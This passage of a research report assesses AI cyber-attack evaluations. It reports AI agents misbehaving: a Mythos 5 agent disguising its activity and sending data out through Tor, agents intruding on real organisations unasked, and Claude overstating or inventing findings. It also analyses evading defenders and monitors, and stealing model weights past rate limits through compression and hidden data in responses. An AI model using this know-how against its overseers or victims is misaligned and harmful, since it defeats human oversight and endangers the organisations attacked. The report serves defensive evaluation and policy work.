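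| The Last Ones | Network access and a goal | Yes | 6 of 10 runs finished, as of May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | Network access, a goal and unintended reach into internal systems | No | 12 of 12 runs finished |

The scores fall over the first three rows, as the models receive less help with the route, then rise to 100% in the last, where nobody knew of a route. The rise is probably because the Astra models were much stronger than the models in the other tests, although their unintended access to internal systems may have helped too. Nobody has published a version of Zero Energy in which the models receive an expert's plan, so we don't know how much having to plan alone still limits them. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol that way would help show whether it failed because it couldn't find the route or because it lacked the technical skill to follow one.

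The scoring also differs. Mamun and colleagues' best-run figures show what a model managed once, while AISI reports how many runs succeeded, which is a better guide to how dependable an attack would be. Zero Energy has the further advantage that a computer can check success, which requires one correct credential. When a model is scored on a task list it wrote itself, a modest plan can earn a better score than an ambitious one.

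RAND's retest gives less information about long-range planning, because an agent could finish each challenge within an hour. Irregular's CyScenarioBench resembles a real organisation more closely, but its published totals don't separate lateral movement from deception and other skills.

### What the published ranges leave untested

An intruder in a large network has many more possible moves to search through. With 20 machines, about the size of The Last Ones, there are 380 possible moves between machines. With 10,000 machines there are about 100 million. Most of these moves are impossible or useless, and an intruder can often rule out whole groups at once, so the real difficulty grows more slowly than the number of moves. A large network also has more places for administrators to make mistakes. A model that reads quickly might do well there, or it might use up its budget exploring parts of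 the company that don't matter. AISI's ranges are too small to show which would happen.

Old companies also accumulate clutter, such as forgotten servers and the accounts of people who left years ago. Zero Energy has none of this. Clutter generally gives intruders more openings, which is one reason to think that many real networks would be easier to attack. But it also produces false leads. An old account may look powerful but give access to nothing, and records of who has access to what may be wrong. Experienced intruders learn to recognise these false leads, but it is not yet known whether models can do so without wasting days on them.

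When a cloud provider manages an organisation's logins, an intruder may reach more data by acquiring new permissions, without moving to another machine. In a real attack that Ankura (2026) summarises, an AI-assisted attacker went from a foothold to broad control of a large Amazon cloud environment in about 72 hours, repeatedly using newly acquired credentials to gain more access. One case can't show how often this works or how much AI contributed, and AISI's published ranges don't measure this kind of movement.

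Isolated networks would be the hardest test for the models, and they matter most for an AI developer that follows the draft SL5 standard for protecting model weights. In AISI's ranges, the attacker's machine has a network connection to the target. If the valuable systems have no outside connection, stolen credentials alone aren't enough, because there is nowhere to enter them. Someone has to carry a device or a program across the gap. A model running on outside servers also couldn't observe the results or correct its mistakes, so the hypothesis-and-experiment approach that worked on Zero Energy would fail. AISI plans to strengthen network isolation in the next version of the range, which would test the barriers between connected parts of a network, but a fully disconnected network would need a different kind of test.

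## What do public results show about staying hidden from defenders?

AI attackers have so far looked poor at avoiding detection. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026), an agent told to be stealthy still set off 4,157 alerts in 32 minutes. But most tests give the model no reason to be stealthy, and many include no defenders. The results are therefore much better evidence of how models behave by default than of what a model could do for a careful operator.

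### The four observers

An intruder has to hide from four kinds of observer, and each has access to different evidence.

*Automated tools* on the target's machines record activity and raise an alert when it matches a suspicious pattern. They run continuously but miss anything they haven't been set up to detect.

People who watch the alerts decide which ones matter. They can notice suspicious activity under a valid login, such as an accountant's account opening research files at night, but they can also overlook a real alert among thousands of false ones.

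*Investigators* start work after someone discovers the intrusion, and may spend months comparing evidence from many victims. An intruder can hide from the other observers for a long time and still fail to hide from investigators, as the SVR did after the SolarWinds operation.

The company that hosts the AI model can see the attacker's instructions and the model's replies, so it may spot an attack that the victim hasn't noticed. Model providers have caught real campaigns this way. A state can avoid this monitoring by running a model on its own machines.

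Many public tests have no observer, and the rest usually have only automated tools. Zero Energy, for instance, had endpoint protection but no security team. AISI's staging environment had unusually realistic tools.

A few researchers have used AI in place of human defenders. Mayoral-Vilches' team compared attackers facing AI defenders with attackers facing none. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) then had agents imitate five state hacking groups while AI defenders tried to stop them. *ZERO-APT* (2026) also includes an AI defender, which reads only system logs, not the attacker's plans. In *StealthBench*, Dawson and Wood (2026) instead use a panel of three AI models to review the attacking agent's own record of its work, which no real defender has.

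| Test | Automated tools | People watching alerts | Later investigators | Host of the AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Irregular's Evasion tasks | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Dawson and Wood | No | No | AI panel with the attacker's record | No |
| *ZERO-APT* | Yes | AI stand-in | No | No |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Yes | AI stand-in | No | No |
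| Balassone and colleagues | Yes | AI stand-in | Partly, through a comparison of techniques | No |

### Irregular's Evasion tasks

Besides its larger benchmarks, Irregular has a suite of 22 short tasks called Atomic Challenges, divided into three areas.

| Area | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network Attack Simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability Research and Exploitation | 85% | 100% |
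| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra is clearly the stronger attacker overall, but its Evasion score barely changed. One explanation is a real limit on its ability to stay hidden. Stealth is hard to improve by trial and error, both in training and during a test, because an attacker usually finds out within seconds whether an exploit has worked but may never learn that it has set off an alert.

The score could also be flat because there are few Evasion tasks, in which case luck could easily hide a modest improvement. Irregular doesn't give the number, but its other figures imply at least five if every task counts equally. Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once and had perfect scores in the other two areas, so the two tasks it never solved must be Evasion tasks. With two zeros, an average of 52% requires at least five tasks.

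Uneven task difficulty could have the same effect. Astra could not solve two of the Evasion tasks. It averaged about 87% on the rest if there are exactly five tasks in total, or 65% if there are ten. When a set mixes tasks both models nearly always solve with tasks neither can solve, the score has little room to change, even if the newer model is better at problems of intermediate difficulty.

The result is therefore good evidence that Astra hadn't mastered these tasks, but only weak evidence that its stealth hadn't improved. Results for each task and details of which observer the tasks include would help distinguish between the explanations. On CyScenarioBench, where simulated monitoring reacts to the attacker, Astra's average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Better stealth may have contributed, but so may better planning or exploitation.

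### Why a noisy model may still be able to be quiet

If a test scores only whether a model reaches its goal, guessing thousands of passwords is a sensible choice whenever it's faster than searching patiently for the right one. A model that makes noise this way may still be able to search patiently.

The agent that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested is stronger evidence of a weakness, because it was explicitly told to be patient and leave few traces, and it faced a defender who could block it. But the researchers scored it on how many machines it took over, and its sessions lasted hours, while a spy might spread the same work over months. They leave open whether instructions alone can produce realistic stealth, and they warn that such a noisy attacker probably made their defenders look better than they were.

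Instructions can bring out skills that a model doesn't show by default. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the AI systems behind attacks, cites a test of an attack agent called Rouxii on honeypots, decoy systems that defenders use to attract intruders. Rouxii correctly identified open-source honeypots in 19% of cases by default and in 97% when its instructions included specific clues. People supplied those clues, but a state-grade attacker has people who could do the same.

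In AISI's July 2026 incident, a Mythos 5 agent disguised its earlier activity, which also suggests that models may try to hide when they have a reason. This is only one case, and AISI's security team still caught the agent.

A better test would penalise agents for behaviour that could expose them. Dawson and Wood built 14 scenarios from 11 real cases in which agents found genuine vulnerabilities but behaved carelessly, for instance by leaving login details in public uploads or deleting live resources to prove they had access. They count quiet successes separately from successes that exposed the agent, which distinguishes a model that can't do the job from one that can do it only noisily. However, an AI panel judges whether behaviour looks careless, and a real security team might miss some of it or notice something else.

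An attack can go undetected because the defender is weak, even if the attacker isn't stealthy. In one of the runs by Balassone and colleagues, the attacker made more than 80,000 password guesses and the AI defender failed to detect them. On a test range with no monitoring, every attack goes undetected, however clumsy. Before crediting a model with stealth, testers should check that the same observer catches a deliberately noisy attack. They also need long runs, because each step adds to the risk of detection.

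### Attackers with and without AI defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, as the attacker in every defended run. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers. On the two most realistic ranges, the defender had a 30-minute head start, administrator credentials and a full description of the network.

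One of these ranges simulates a technology company with firewalls and central monitoring. Its designers left default passwords on some of the security tools, so it is not a hardened target. The other simulates a hospital group and a government agency, with stronger passwords and barriers between parts of the network.

| Range | Defender | Machines taken over | Length of attack | First detection |
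|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min | No defender |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min | About 2 hours |
| Company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min | About 20 minutes |
| Hospital and agency | None | 16, including some beyond the 15 expected | About 48 h over five sessions | No defender |
| Hospital and agency | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min | 32 minutes |
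| Hospital and agency | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min | Never |

The clearest success was Opus 4.6's defence of the hospital and agency. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. But alias2-mini also lost no machines there, even though it was watching the wrong part of the network, because the existing passwords and barriers stopped the attack.

It's also hard to tell from the comparison with undefended runs how much difference the defender made, partly because each combination had only one defended run. The undefended attacker took over all those hospital and agency machines in about 48 hours, but its first session, which lasted about four hours, reached only three. On the company range, an earlier undefended session ended with six machines, the same number as the run against Opus 4.6, which the researchers attribute to crashing workstations in the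 undefended session.

On smaller networks, the attacker captured no flags when an AI defender ran on every machine or when a single defender controlled them all. Without a defender, it captured all 6 flags on a 6-machine network and 20 of 30 on a 30-machine one. On the larger network, however, the defenders succeeded by making every server unreachable, which would also stop a company's business.

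The paper's headline figure is that defenders cut attacker success to between 0 and 55%, but this excludes its results for weaker defensive setups. When a single defender protected one machine, the attacker still captured 4 of 6 flags on the small network and 18 to 21 of 30 on the large one. The figure also excludes the alias2-mini run on the company range, where the attacker took over as many machines as it had with no defender.

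The researchers have a commercial interest in these results. Most work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, and others work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the two realistic ranges. The paper declares no competing interests, but it does report alias2-mini's failures in detail, including that it locked itself out of its own machine four hours into the company run. The paper's conclusion that smaller models can mount "competent defenses" is generous, since alias2-mini made no measurable difference on the company range.

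### Agents imitating five state groups

Balassone and colleagues used the same two ranges, attacker model and pair of defenders. They instructed the attacker to imitate one of five groups: APT28, APT29 and Sandworm from Russia, APT41 from China, and Lazarus from North Korea. They ran every combination of group, range and defender once, for a total of 20 experiments of about six hours each. The team comes from much the same companies and also declares no competing interests.

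All ten attacks on the company succeeded, taking over between 2 and 12 machines. All ten attacks on the hospital and agency failed or ended in stalemate, though one attacker reached two machines after the defender's session had ended. This pattern held regardless of which group the attacker imitated or which defender it faced. The biggest practical difference was whether the defender changed the factory passwords on security tools before the attack began.

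Detection depended heavily on which model was watching. Opus 4.6 detected the attacker in nine of its ten runs, after a median of 30 minutes. The smaller model detected the attacker in four runs and missed it in three, and its other three runs produced no usable detection time. The paper's text gives a total of three undetected runs, but its table lists four.

Early detection didn't guarantee a good defence. In the run with the fastest detection, after eight minutes, the attacker still went on to take over all 12 machines, including the defender's own. A stealth test that stops at the first alert would have scored that attack as a failure.

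The researchers report that no agent used traditional evasion techniques, even when imitating groups known for them, but their tables list some attackers as using encrypted communications and disabling security tools. Overall, the agents did more to disable defences than to hide. In eight of the ten company runs, they also took over one of the defenders' monitoring tools and issued commands through it. This hid some of their activity, but they were able to do it because of passwords that nobody had changed.

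Telling an agent to imitate a stealthy group made no clear difference to how long it stayed hidden. The instructions for APT29, the SVR group behind SolarWinds, described operations lasting months or years, while those for APT28 described a more aggressive style. The APT29 agent stayed hidden longer in two of the three comparable pairs of runs. The test lasted six hours, so no agent could wait for months.

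### How well AI defenders stand in for a human team

AI defenders are much better than none. They read alerts, choose a response and change conditions while the attacker is working. But they make recognisable mistakes. In the company run that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe, Opus 4.6 changed the administrators' passwords but left the records of those changes where the attacker could read them.

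But the AI defenders had an easier job than a human team in important ways. Balassone and colleagues told them that an attack was coming soon, and it came about half an hour later. Real teams monitor the ordinary activity of thousands of employees for years without knowing when an attack will come. False alarms waste their time and damage their credibility, and neither paper measures how many the AI defenders raised.

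AISI's human team had no such warning before the July 2026 incident and took three days to notice it. The agents were attacking outsiders rather than AISI's network, so the comparison doesn't show that AI defenders are faster than people. It does show that detection is much harder when nobody expects an attack.

The defender in *ZERO-APT* has three levels of strength, and only the weakest has to find the attacker among normal activity. The level meant to represent a routine company security team gets logs without that activity. Real company logs contain it, so the defender's success at that level could overstate how well it would do in practice.

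Human teams can also do things the AI defenders couldn't, such as phoning an employee about a strange login, calling in outside specialists or learning from attacks on other companies. Neither study included a human team, so the results show that another AI noticed an old model's activity most of the time, but not how often a newer model would escape an experienced human team.

### Can investigators tell who ran an AI attack?

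Investigators often attribute an intrusion by comparing its techniques with those of known groups. Governments use these attributions to justify sanctions and criminal charges. Balassone and colleagues argue that AI undermines this method because it could let anyone imitate a state group. On the company range, between 55% and 80% of the techniques they observed also appeared in MITRE's profile of the group that the agent was imitating.

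The researchers also argue that AI attackers leave generic traces. All 20 attacks opened with the same three techniques, whichever group the agent was meant to imitate. This weakens the claim that the imitations were convincing, since good imitations of five groups should leave different traces. The researchers respond that attacks look alike at the start and become more distinctive later, which their results partly support.

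However, the matching figures are weaker evidence of imitation than they seem. MITRE's profiles of these groups are long and include many common techniques, so an agent with no group to imitate might also score well. The paper reports no such run and doesn't compare each attack with the profiles of other groups. The agents' instructions also came from the same MITRE pages the researchers used for scoring. And the agents wrote no custom malware, which often distinguishes one group from another.

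The similarity between attacks may also come from the test design. Every attacker used the same model and scaffold, and attackers on the same range received the same opening message. A small follow-up with a different scaffold reproduced the distinctive traces of only two groups, and the researchers haven't yet tested the rest.

False clues aren't new either. The study's description of Sandworm mentions malware from 2018 with code planted to point to North Korea and China. AI could make this kind of deception easier, but investigators already have to allow for it.

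AI-run attacks may leave evidence that identifies the model and scaffold rather than the group behind them. According to *Say Shibboleth*, researchers began trying to collect this evidence in late 2024 by seeding honeypots (decoy systems) with text that led attacking agents to reveal themselves. Such evidence may become harder to collect because developers increasingly train models to resist this kind of text, and agents can learn to recognise honeypots.

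Even a perfect fingerprint of this kind would identify the model but not who used it, because thousands of customers may use the same one. A company that hosts the model may be able to use its records to connect the attack to an account, but no such records exist if a state runs the model itself.

A blind test could measure how often analysts blame the wrong state. Researchers would give experienced analysts the traces of intrusions by human teams and by several models with different scaffolds, some of them imitating a known group, and ask who or what was responsible. The test would leave out the intercepted communications and human sources that governments can use. A government may correctly attribute an attack that outside analysts can't, but the public usually has no way to check.

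## Can tests that last hours show long-term access or the theft of large data?

A two-day test can show whether an intruder's access survives a restart or a password change, because testers can trigger those events at any time. But it is too short to show whether the intruder would stay unnoticed for four months. No published test appears to have required an AI system to steal a file as large as a frontier model's weights.

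Persistence and exfiltration are linked because a limit on outgoing data forces a thief to stay longer. If a file takes ten days to leave the network, the thief needs working access for all ten.

### What access has to survive

Intruders can lose their access even if nobody suspects them. A restart wipes programs that run only in memory, an update may close the flaw they came in through, and a routine password change makes a stolen login useless. A deliberate clean-up is harder to survive, but defenders often remove only what they find, so an intruder with a second way in can return. The Exchange attackers' remote-control programs, for example, could still give them access after the original flaw was fixed.

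In February 2024, CISA and partner agencies from several countries said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had broken into American critical infrastructure. They had seen signs that the group kept its access to some victims for at least five years. Its targets included water, energy, transport and communications systems, and it could have disrupted energy and water controls, according to Axios' *China had "persistent" access to U.S. critical infrastructure* (2024). An intruder who mostly waits gives defenders less to notice than one who copies files, so five years is probably a poor guide to how long a data thief could stay.

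Mandiant, which investigates intrusions for its clients, gives broader figures in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). The median dwell time (the time from break-in to discovery) was 14 days across its 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Koreans who had taken IT jobs at the victim companies.

| Access or test run | Length |
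|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, median success | 42.6 hours |
| Undefended attack on the simulated hospital and agency | About 48 hours, over five sessions |
| Mandiant's cases, overall median | 14 days |
| Mandiant's espionage cases, median | 122 days |
| Intrusions using the BRICKSTORM backdoor | Up to nearly 400 days |
| Volt Typhoon, some victims | At least five years |

The first two rows list some of the longest published AI attacks on simulated networks. Mandiant's median espionage case lasted about 61 times as long as the longer of the two. The true gap may be wider, since Mandiant can't count undiscovered intrusions. The 14-day figure is less relevant to espionage because it includes intrusions by criminals who reveal themselves by demanding a ransom.

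### Why two quiet days prove little

Suppose defenders have the same chance, p, of discovering an intruder each day. The intruder then stays hidden for T days with probability (1 − p)^T. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) uses this formula to model the theft of LLM weights and assumes a 0.1% daily chance of discovery. The table compares that assumption with a daily chance of 1%.

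| Daily chance of discovery | Hidden for 2 days | Hidden for 122 days | Hidden for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 89% | 16% |
| 1% | 98% | 29% | Almost never |

The two intruders look almost identical over two days, but probably only one would last four months. Repeating the test doesn't help much, because even at the higher detection rate, there is a 79% chance that twelve two-day runs would all go undetected.

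A real intruder's chance of being discovered changes from day to day. It may fall after the noisy break-in, then jump when another victim finds the same intruder and warns others. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, and in the rest they first heard from someone outside. The published AI tests don't simulate such warnings.

Time also helps the intruder because, as Kutscher notes, many organisations delete their activity records after 90 days. If an intruder has been inside for nearly 400 days, the records of the break-in are gone, and defenders may not know which entry point to close.

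### Does any test score access after defenders respond?

No published AI test appears to check whether an attacker still has access after a full clean-up. AISI's ranges have had no defenders to clean up, and a Zero Energy run ended as soon as the model recovered the credential. The experiments with AI defenders come closer, because those defenders could change passwords and block the attacker. But Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted the machines the attacker took over, not who still had access after a full clean-up.

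AISI has two benchmarks on related skills. RepliBench measures abilities a model would need to copy itself, and SandboxEscapeBench tests whether an agent can break out of the isolated environment it runs in. A model could do well on both and still lose its access to a company's network when the security team resets every password.

A direct test of long-term access wouldn't need to last for months. Testers could let a model establish itself on a cyber range, then pause it while a response team restarts the machines, installs updates, changes passwords and removes whatever it finds. The model would then have a day to regain control using only its own notes. Its score would depend heavily on how well the team cleaned up, so testers would need to repeat the exercise with both a careless team and a thorough one. This would show whether a model can prepare for eviction, but not how likely it is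 to be discovered over several months.

### Is persistence easy for an administrator?

Persistence may take little skill once an intruder has administrative control, because administrators can create accounts and grant permissions, and their activity looks legitimate. If so, a model that can take over a network can also stay there, and this gap in the evidence is less worrying because the Zero Energy result already covers most of what persistence requires.

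Volt Typhoon's methods partly support this argument. According to Axios, the group relied heavily on stolen administrator credentials to keep its access. The SolarWinds backdoor, hidden in software the victims wanted, is another example.

However, the agencies that studied Volt Typhoon say the group dedicated "ongoing resources" to maintaining access and understanding each target after the break-in, as quoted in iTnews' *Chinese attackers camped on US networks for five years*. They also attribute its persistence partly to strong operational security. Using an administrator's account takes little technical skill, but using it for years without doing anything an administrator wouldn't do takes judgement, and AI agents have so far looked weak at avoiding detection.

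The argument is even weaker once defenders know about the intruder, because administrators' passwords are among the first things they should change. The credential the Astra models recovered would stop working as soon as someone changed that password.

Groups that expect a clean-up set up their access to survive it. The BRICKSTORM backdoor, for example, runs on network devices such as VPN appliances, which connect remote staff to the company and usually can't run ordinary security software. Kutscher says this kind of access routinely survives restarts and standard clean-ups. It depends on custom malware and a well-chosen hiding place, so persistence at this level does take skill.

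Attempts to evict intruders have had mixed results. Days before the 2024 advisory, the United States announced that it had disrupted a Volt Typhoon operation, according to iTnews. The agencies still published guidance on countering the group's methods, so they evidently didn't consider the threat over. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' company test, the AI defender changed passwords carelessly, which gave the attacker a possible way back in without any preparation. The same defender contained the attacker on the hospital and agency range, but the attacker had never controlled a machine there, so the defender didn't have to evict an intruder with established administrator access.

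Administrative control is probably enough to keep long-term access to a network that nobody monitors. It is much less likely to be enough against an organisation with continuous monitoring and a practised response team. The AI results therefore support a claim about persistence on poorly monitored networks, but not on networks with those defences.

### Stealing a terabyte

To exfiltrate data, a thief first has to find it, and it may be under an unhelpful name on one of thousands of machines. Then they have to gather it, which can mean reading pieces from many servers and storing a copy without filling a disk or slowing a system that people use. Finally, they have to send it out through whatever connections the network allows. Zero Energy told the models what to recover and never required them to send out a large file.

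The target in Zero Energy is the stored form of one password, which is 16 bytes long. The weights of Mistral Large 4, which has 1.05 trillion parameters, take up about 1.05 terabytes at one byte per parameter, or roughly 66 billion times as much. At 10 megabits a second, the password data would take about 13 millionths of a second to transfer, and the weights would take 9.7 days.

Compression can greatly shorten this. Companies normally compress a model only as far as they can while still running it efficiently. A thief can compress it much further and repair the damage later with extra training. Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. They cut it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%.

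In the table, the larger model is compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, which shrinks its weights from 1.05 terabytes to about 151 gigabytes. The slowest rate is the one used to illustrate the draft SL5 standard.

| Outgoing rate | 1.05 terabytes | Compressed to 151 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second | 97 days | 14 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.7 days | 1.4 days |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.3 hours | 20 minutes |

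The right-hand column may be too favorable to the thief. When Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 7 billion parameters to about 1.5 bits each, its exam score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%. They had retrained it on far less data, 50 million tokens, so the cause could be the model's size or the shorter retraining. They think larger models may be easier to compress, because the researchers reconstructed the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model quite accurately from a very small file. But they didn't retrain that model and test its abilities.

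A thief may also be unable to use the full connection. Brown and colleagues consider an attacker who already controls a server that runs the model but must hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary responses to fake customers, because the network inspects outgoing traffic. They assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, 200,000 fake accounts that receive text and images, and hidden data making up a tenth of each response. Under those assumptions, the theft would take about 118 days, or under four days if the attacker compresses the weights 32-fold. With text alone, stealing even the compressed weights would take about six months.

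These are calculations, and nobody carried out the theft. The 32-fold compression is extreme, and the model leaves out that sending more data may raise the daily chance of discovery. Still, the calculations show that defenders who set a limit based on the full size of the weights could greatly overestimate how much time they have.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, tested a defence against this kind of hiding. A separate server reruns the model with the same random seed and checks whether the model would plausibly have produced the original response. Small hardware differences cause some normal variation, in which a thief can still hide a little data. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check reduced the hidden data to less than 0.5% of the information sent. In the researchers' example, stealing a terabyte model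 would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

They point out that a very slow theft may be worthless, because the model could be obsolete by the time the last piece arrives. But if the thief could also shrink the file sevenfold, the theft would take about a month instead of 200 days, and the median espionage intruder in Mandiant's data could easily keep access for longer than that.

### What AI developers say about limiting outbound traffic

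In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the large size of the weights helps defenders, because unusual traffic can reveal a theft before most of the file has left. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. The security measures it announced were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, so Anthropic was not claiming that they would stop an intelligence service.

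Public accounts of OpenAI's measures describe which connections are allowed rather than how much data can pass through them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company's internal systems block internet connections by default and that it had physically isolated parts of its infrastructure. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had redrawn its network boundaries so that an intruder who compromises one running job can't use that job alone to reach the internet or the company's internal networks. Such a block can stop a theft completely if it holds, but a rate limit can still slow the theft after other defences have failed.

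Neither company gives a figure for its limit in these accounts, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table applies to either company. No published result appears to show an AI attacker trying to move a file as large as a model's weights past an enforced limit. The closest real event is AISI's July 2026 incident, in which three days passed before the security team noticed data leaving through Tor. At 10 megabits a second, that would have been long enough to send the compressed weights twice.

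A safe test of large data theft would be fairly simple to build. Random numbers take up as much space as real model weights and are worthless to a thief, so testers could put a terabyte of them on a cyber range, limit the outgoing rate and have a security team watch the traffic. Sending the file would take little intelligence, but it would be harder to decide how fast to send it, when to stop and how to resume after losing a connection.

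Limits on outbound data protect small secrets much less than model weights. A thousand pages of plain text come to about 3 megabytes, which would take under three seconds to send at 10 megabits a second, and each page could be useful by itself. Part of a model is worth far less than all of it, so defenders who evict a thief on the ninth day of a ten-day transfer may still prevent most of the harm. Evicting a spy that late would not protect a research plan, because the spy would have finished copying it on the first day.

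## What do real attacks involving AI reveal that tests do not?

Real attacks show that AI systems can carry out most steps of an intrusion against organisations that have not agreed to a test. In the hostile campaigns that investigators have described in detail, people still chose the targets and made the main decisions. No public case clearly shows AI running a state's campaign against a hardened target with continuous monitoring and several independent layers of security. Such a campaign could easily stay secret, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that none has happened.

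The real attacks are of two kinds. In a hostile campaign, someone uses AI to attack a victim they have chosen, which shows what attackers find AI useful for. In an unasked intrusion, AI agents break into a real organisation during a test without being told to, which shows what agents can do to real systems when no attacker is directing them.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its model. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reports that the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

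Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people stepped in at about four to six important decisions per campaign.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the targets' systems, several targets at a time | Chose the targets |
| Initial access and exploitation | Found weaknesses, then wrote and tested exploits | Approved the move from looking to attacking |
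| Lateral movement | Tried stolen credentials on internal systems | Approved the use of the credentials |
| Persistence | Created backdoors | Apparently passed the access to other teams for longer operations |
| Operational security | No major role reported | Posed as security testers and split the attack into harmless-looking requests |
| Exfiltration | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take |

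The percentage measures the amount of work, not its importance. Choosing a target may take one instruction, while scanning it takes hundreds of commands. The SVR's decision to go through SolarWinds would have counted as almost none of the work, although the whole operation depended on it.

Claude's biggest failing was that it often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. For example, it claimed to have login details that didn't work and reported "discoveries" that were already public. People had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This problem is hard to see in many tests because a computer checks the answer, so a false claim carries little penalty. A spy has no such checker and may act on a false claim. However, the campaign is more than a year old, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

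Security specialists criticised the report. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold claims without evidence that others could verify. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does, according to Ars Technica. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, pointed out that the attackers hadn't invented anything new. Anthropic also had to correct its first announcement, replacing a claim of thousands of requests per second with one of thousands of requests, often several per second.

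The critics are right that outsiders can't check the 80% to 90% figure. Only Anthropic has the full records, and it gains from showing both that its model is powerful and that its monitoring works. But the general claim, that an agent can do most of the technical work of an intrusion, is now much easier to believe. In RAND's later retest, for example, an agent finished whole attack chains with almost no help.

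The report reveals little about hardened targets because Anthropic didn't name the victims or describe their security controls. Technology companies and government agencies often have better security than average, but the few successful intrusions may have been against the weakest of the 30 targets.

### An AI-developed zero-day in criminal hands

In 2026, Google reported a criminal campaign involving a zero-day exploit that AI had developed. The case confirms that real attackers now have access to the exploit-building skills AI has shown in laboratory tests, but it covers only the exploitation stage. A finished exploit also doesn't show how much a person contributed, so the case is better evidence that AI was involved than that it worked alone.

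The case probably matters more for criminals than for states, which can already find or buy zero-days.

### ARTEX, a public attack tool

Most of the named attacks of late 2026 involve a program called ARTEX. The GitHub user Autumn-27 published it in July 2026 for penetration testing, or attacking an organisation, with its permission, to find its weaknesses. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

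ARTEX's developer closed its source code on October 8, but by then people had copied it more than 12,000 times. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026) links ARTEX to about 46% of the servers and other infrastructure it identified worldwide as running AI attack tools.

Microsoft has seen six hacking groups adopt ARTEX. One is Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that the White House says broke into at least eight American telecommunications providers. Salt Typhoon could carry out major operations before ARTEX existed. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) says the groups use the tool to "accelerate their existing workflows" in reconnaissance, attacks on login details and the exploitation of web applications. These uses belong mostly to the early stages of a campaign, and Microsoft's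 account doesn't suggest that ARTEX has taken over Salt Typhoon's whole operation.

Two of Microsoft's cases went further. Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX to try passwords on Microsoft 365 accounts and gained privileged access to an organisation less than three hours after first targeting it. In the other case, an AI agent searched GitHub for exposed login secrets, used what it found, and took data from a Microsoft cloud service that stores passwords and keys, all in five minutes. This is one of the fastest published examples of AI going from reconnaissance to exfiltration at a real victim, but it depended on a secret that was already exposed.

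Storm-0940's attack produced more than 151,000 failed logins, peaking at 2,900 a minute, but still succeeded. Help Net Security reports that ARTEX doesn't hide its behaviour by default, though its operators change details such as the internet address an attack comes from. An attack that takes three hours can succeed even if it sets off alarms, as long as nobody responds until the next morning.

Tests without human defenders can't show how much a slow response helps an attacker. At an organisation with staff on duty around the clock, the same 151,000 failures would probably have ended the attack early. Speed can make up for poor stealth when defenders are slow, but a spy who wants to stay for months still needs stealth.

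### What governments have confirmed

Attacks on several Western governments became public within two weeks in November 2026. Officials have confirmed less about them than the headlines suggest.

| Target | Known effects | AI's role | Attacker | Data theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Several applications taken offline | Confirmed, using a publicly available tool | Not named | No evidence of a breach affecting staff as a whole |
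| Canadian government | Breach of a system that issues export permits | Apparent, according to the government | Not named | Not disclosed |
| UK Department for Work and Pensions | Online welfare and pension services taken offline | Confirmed by the prime minister, but other statements were more cautious | Not named | No evidence of lost customer data, with the investigation still open |
| CIA and at least two other US intelligence agencies | Breach of an unclassified system | ARTEX suspected | China suspected, not confirmed | Some unclassified information exposed |

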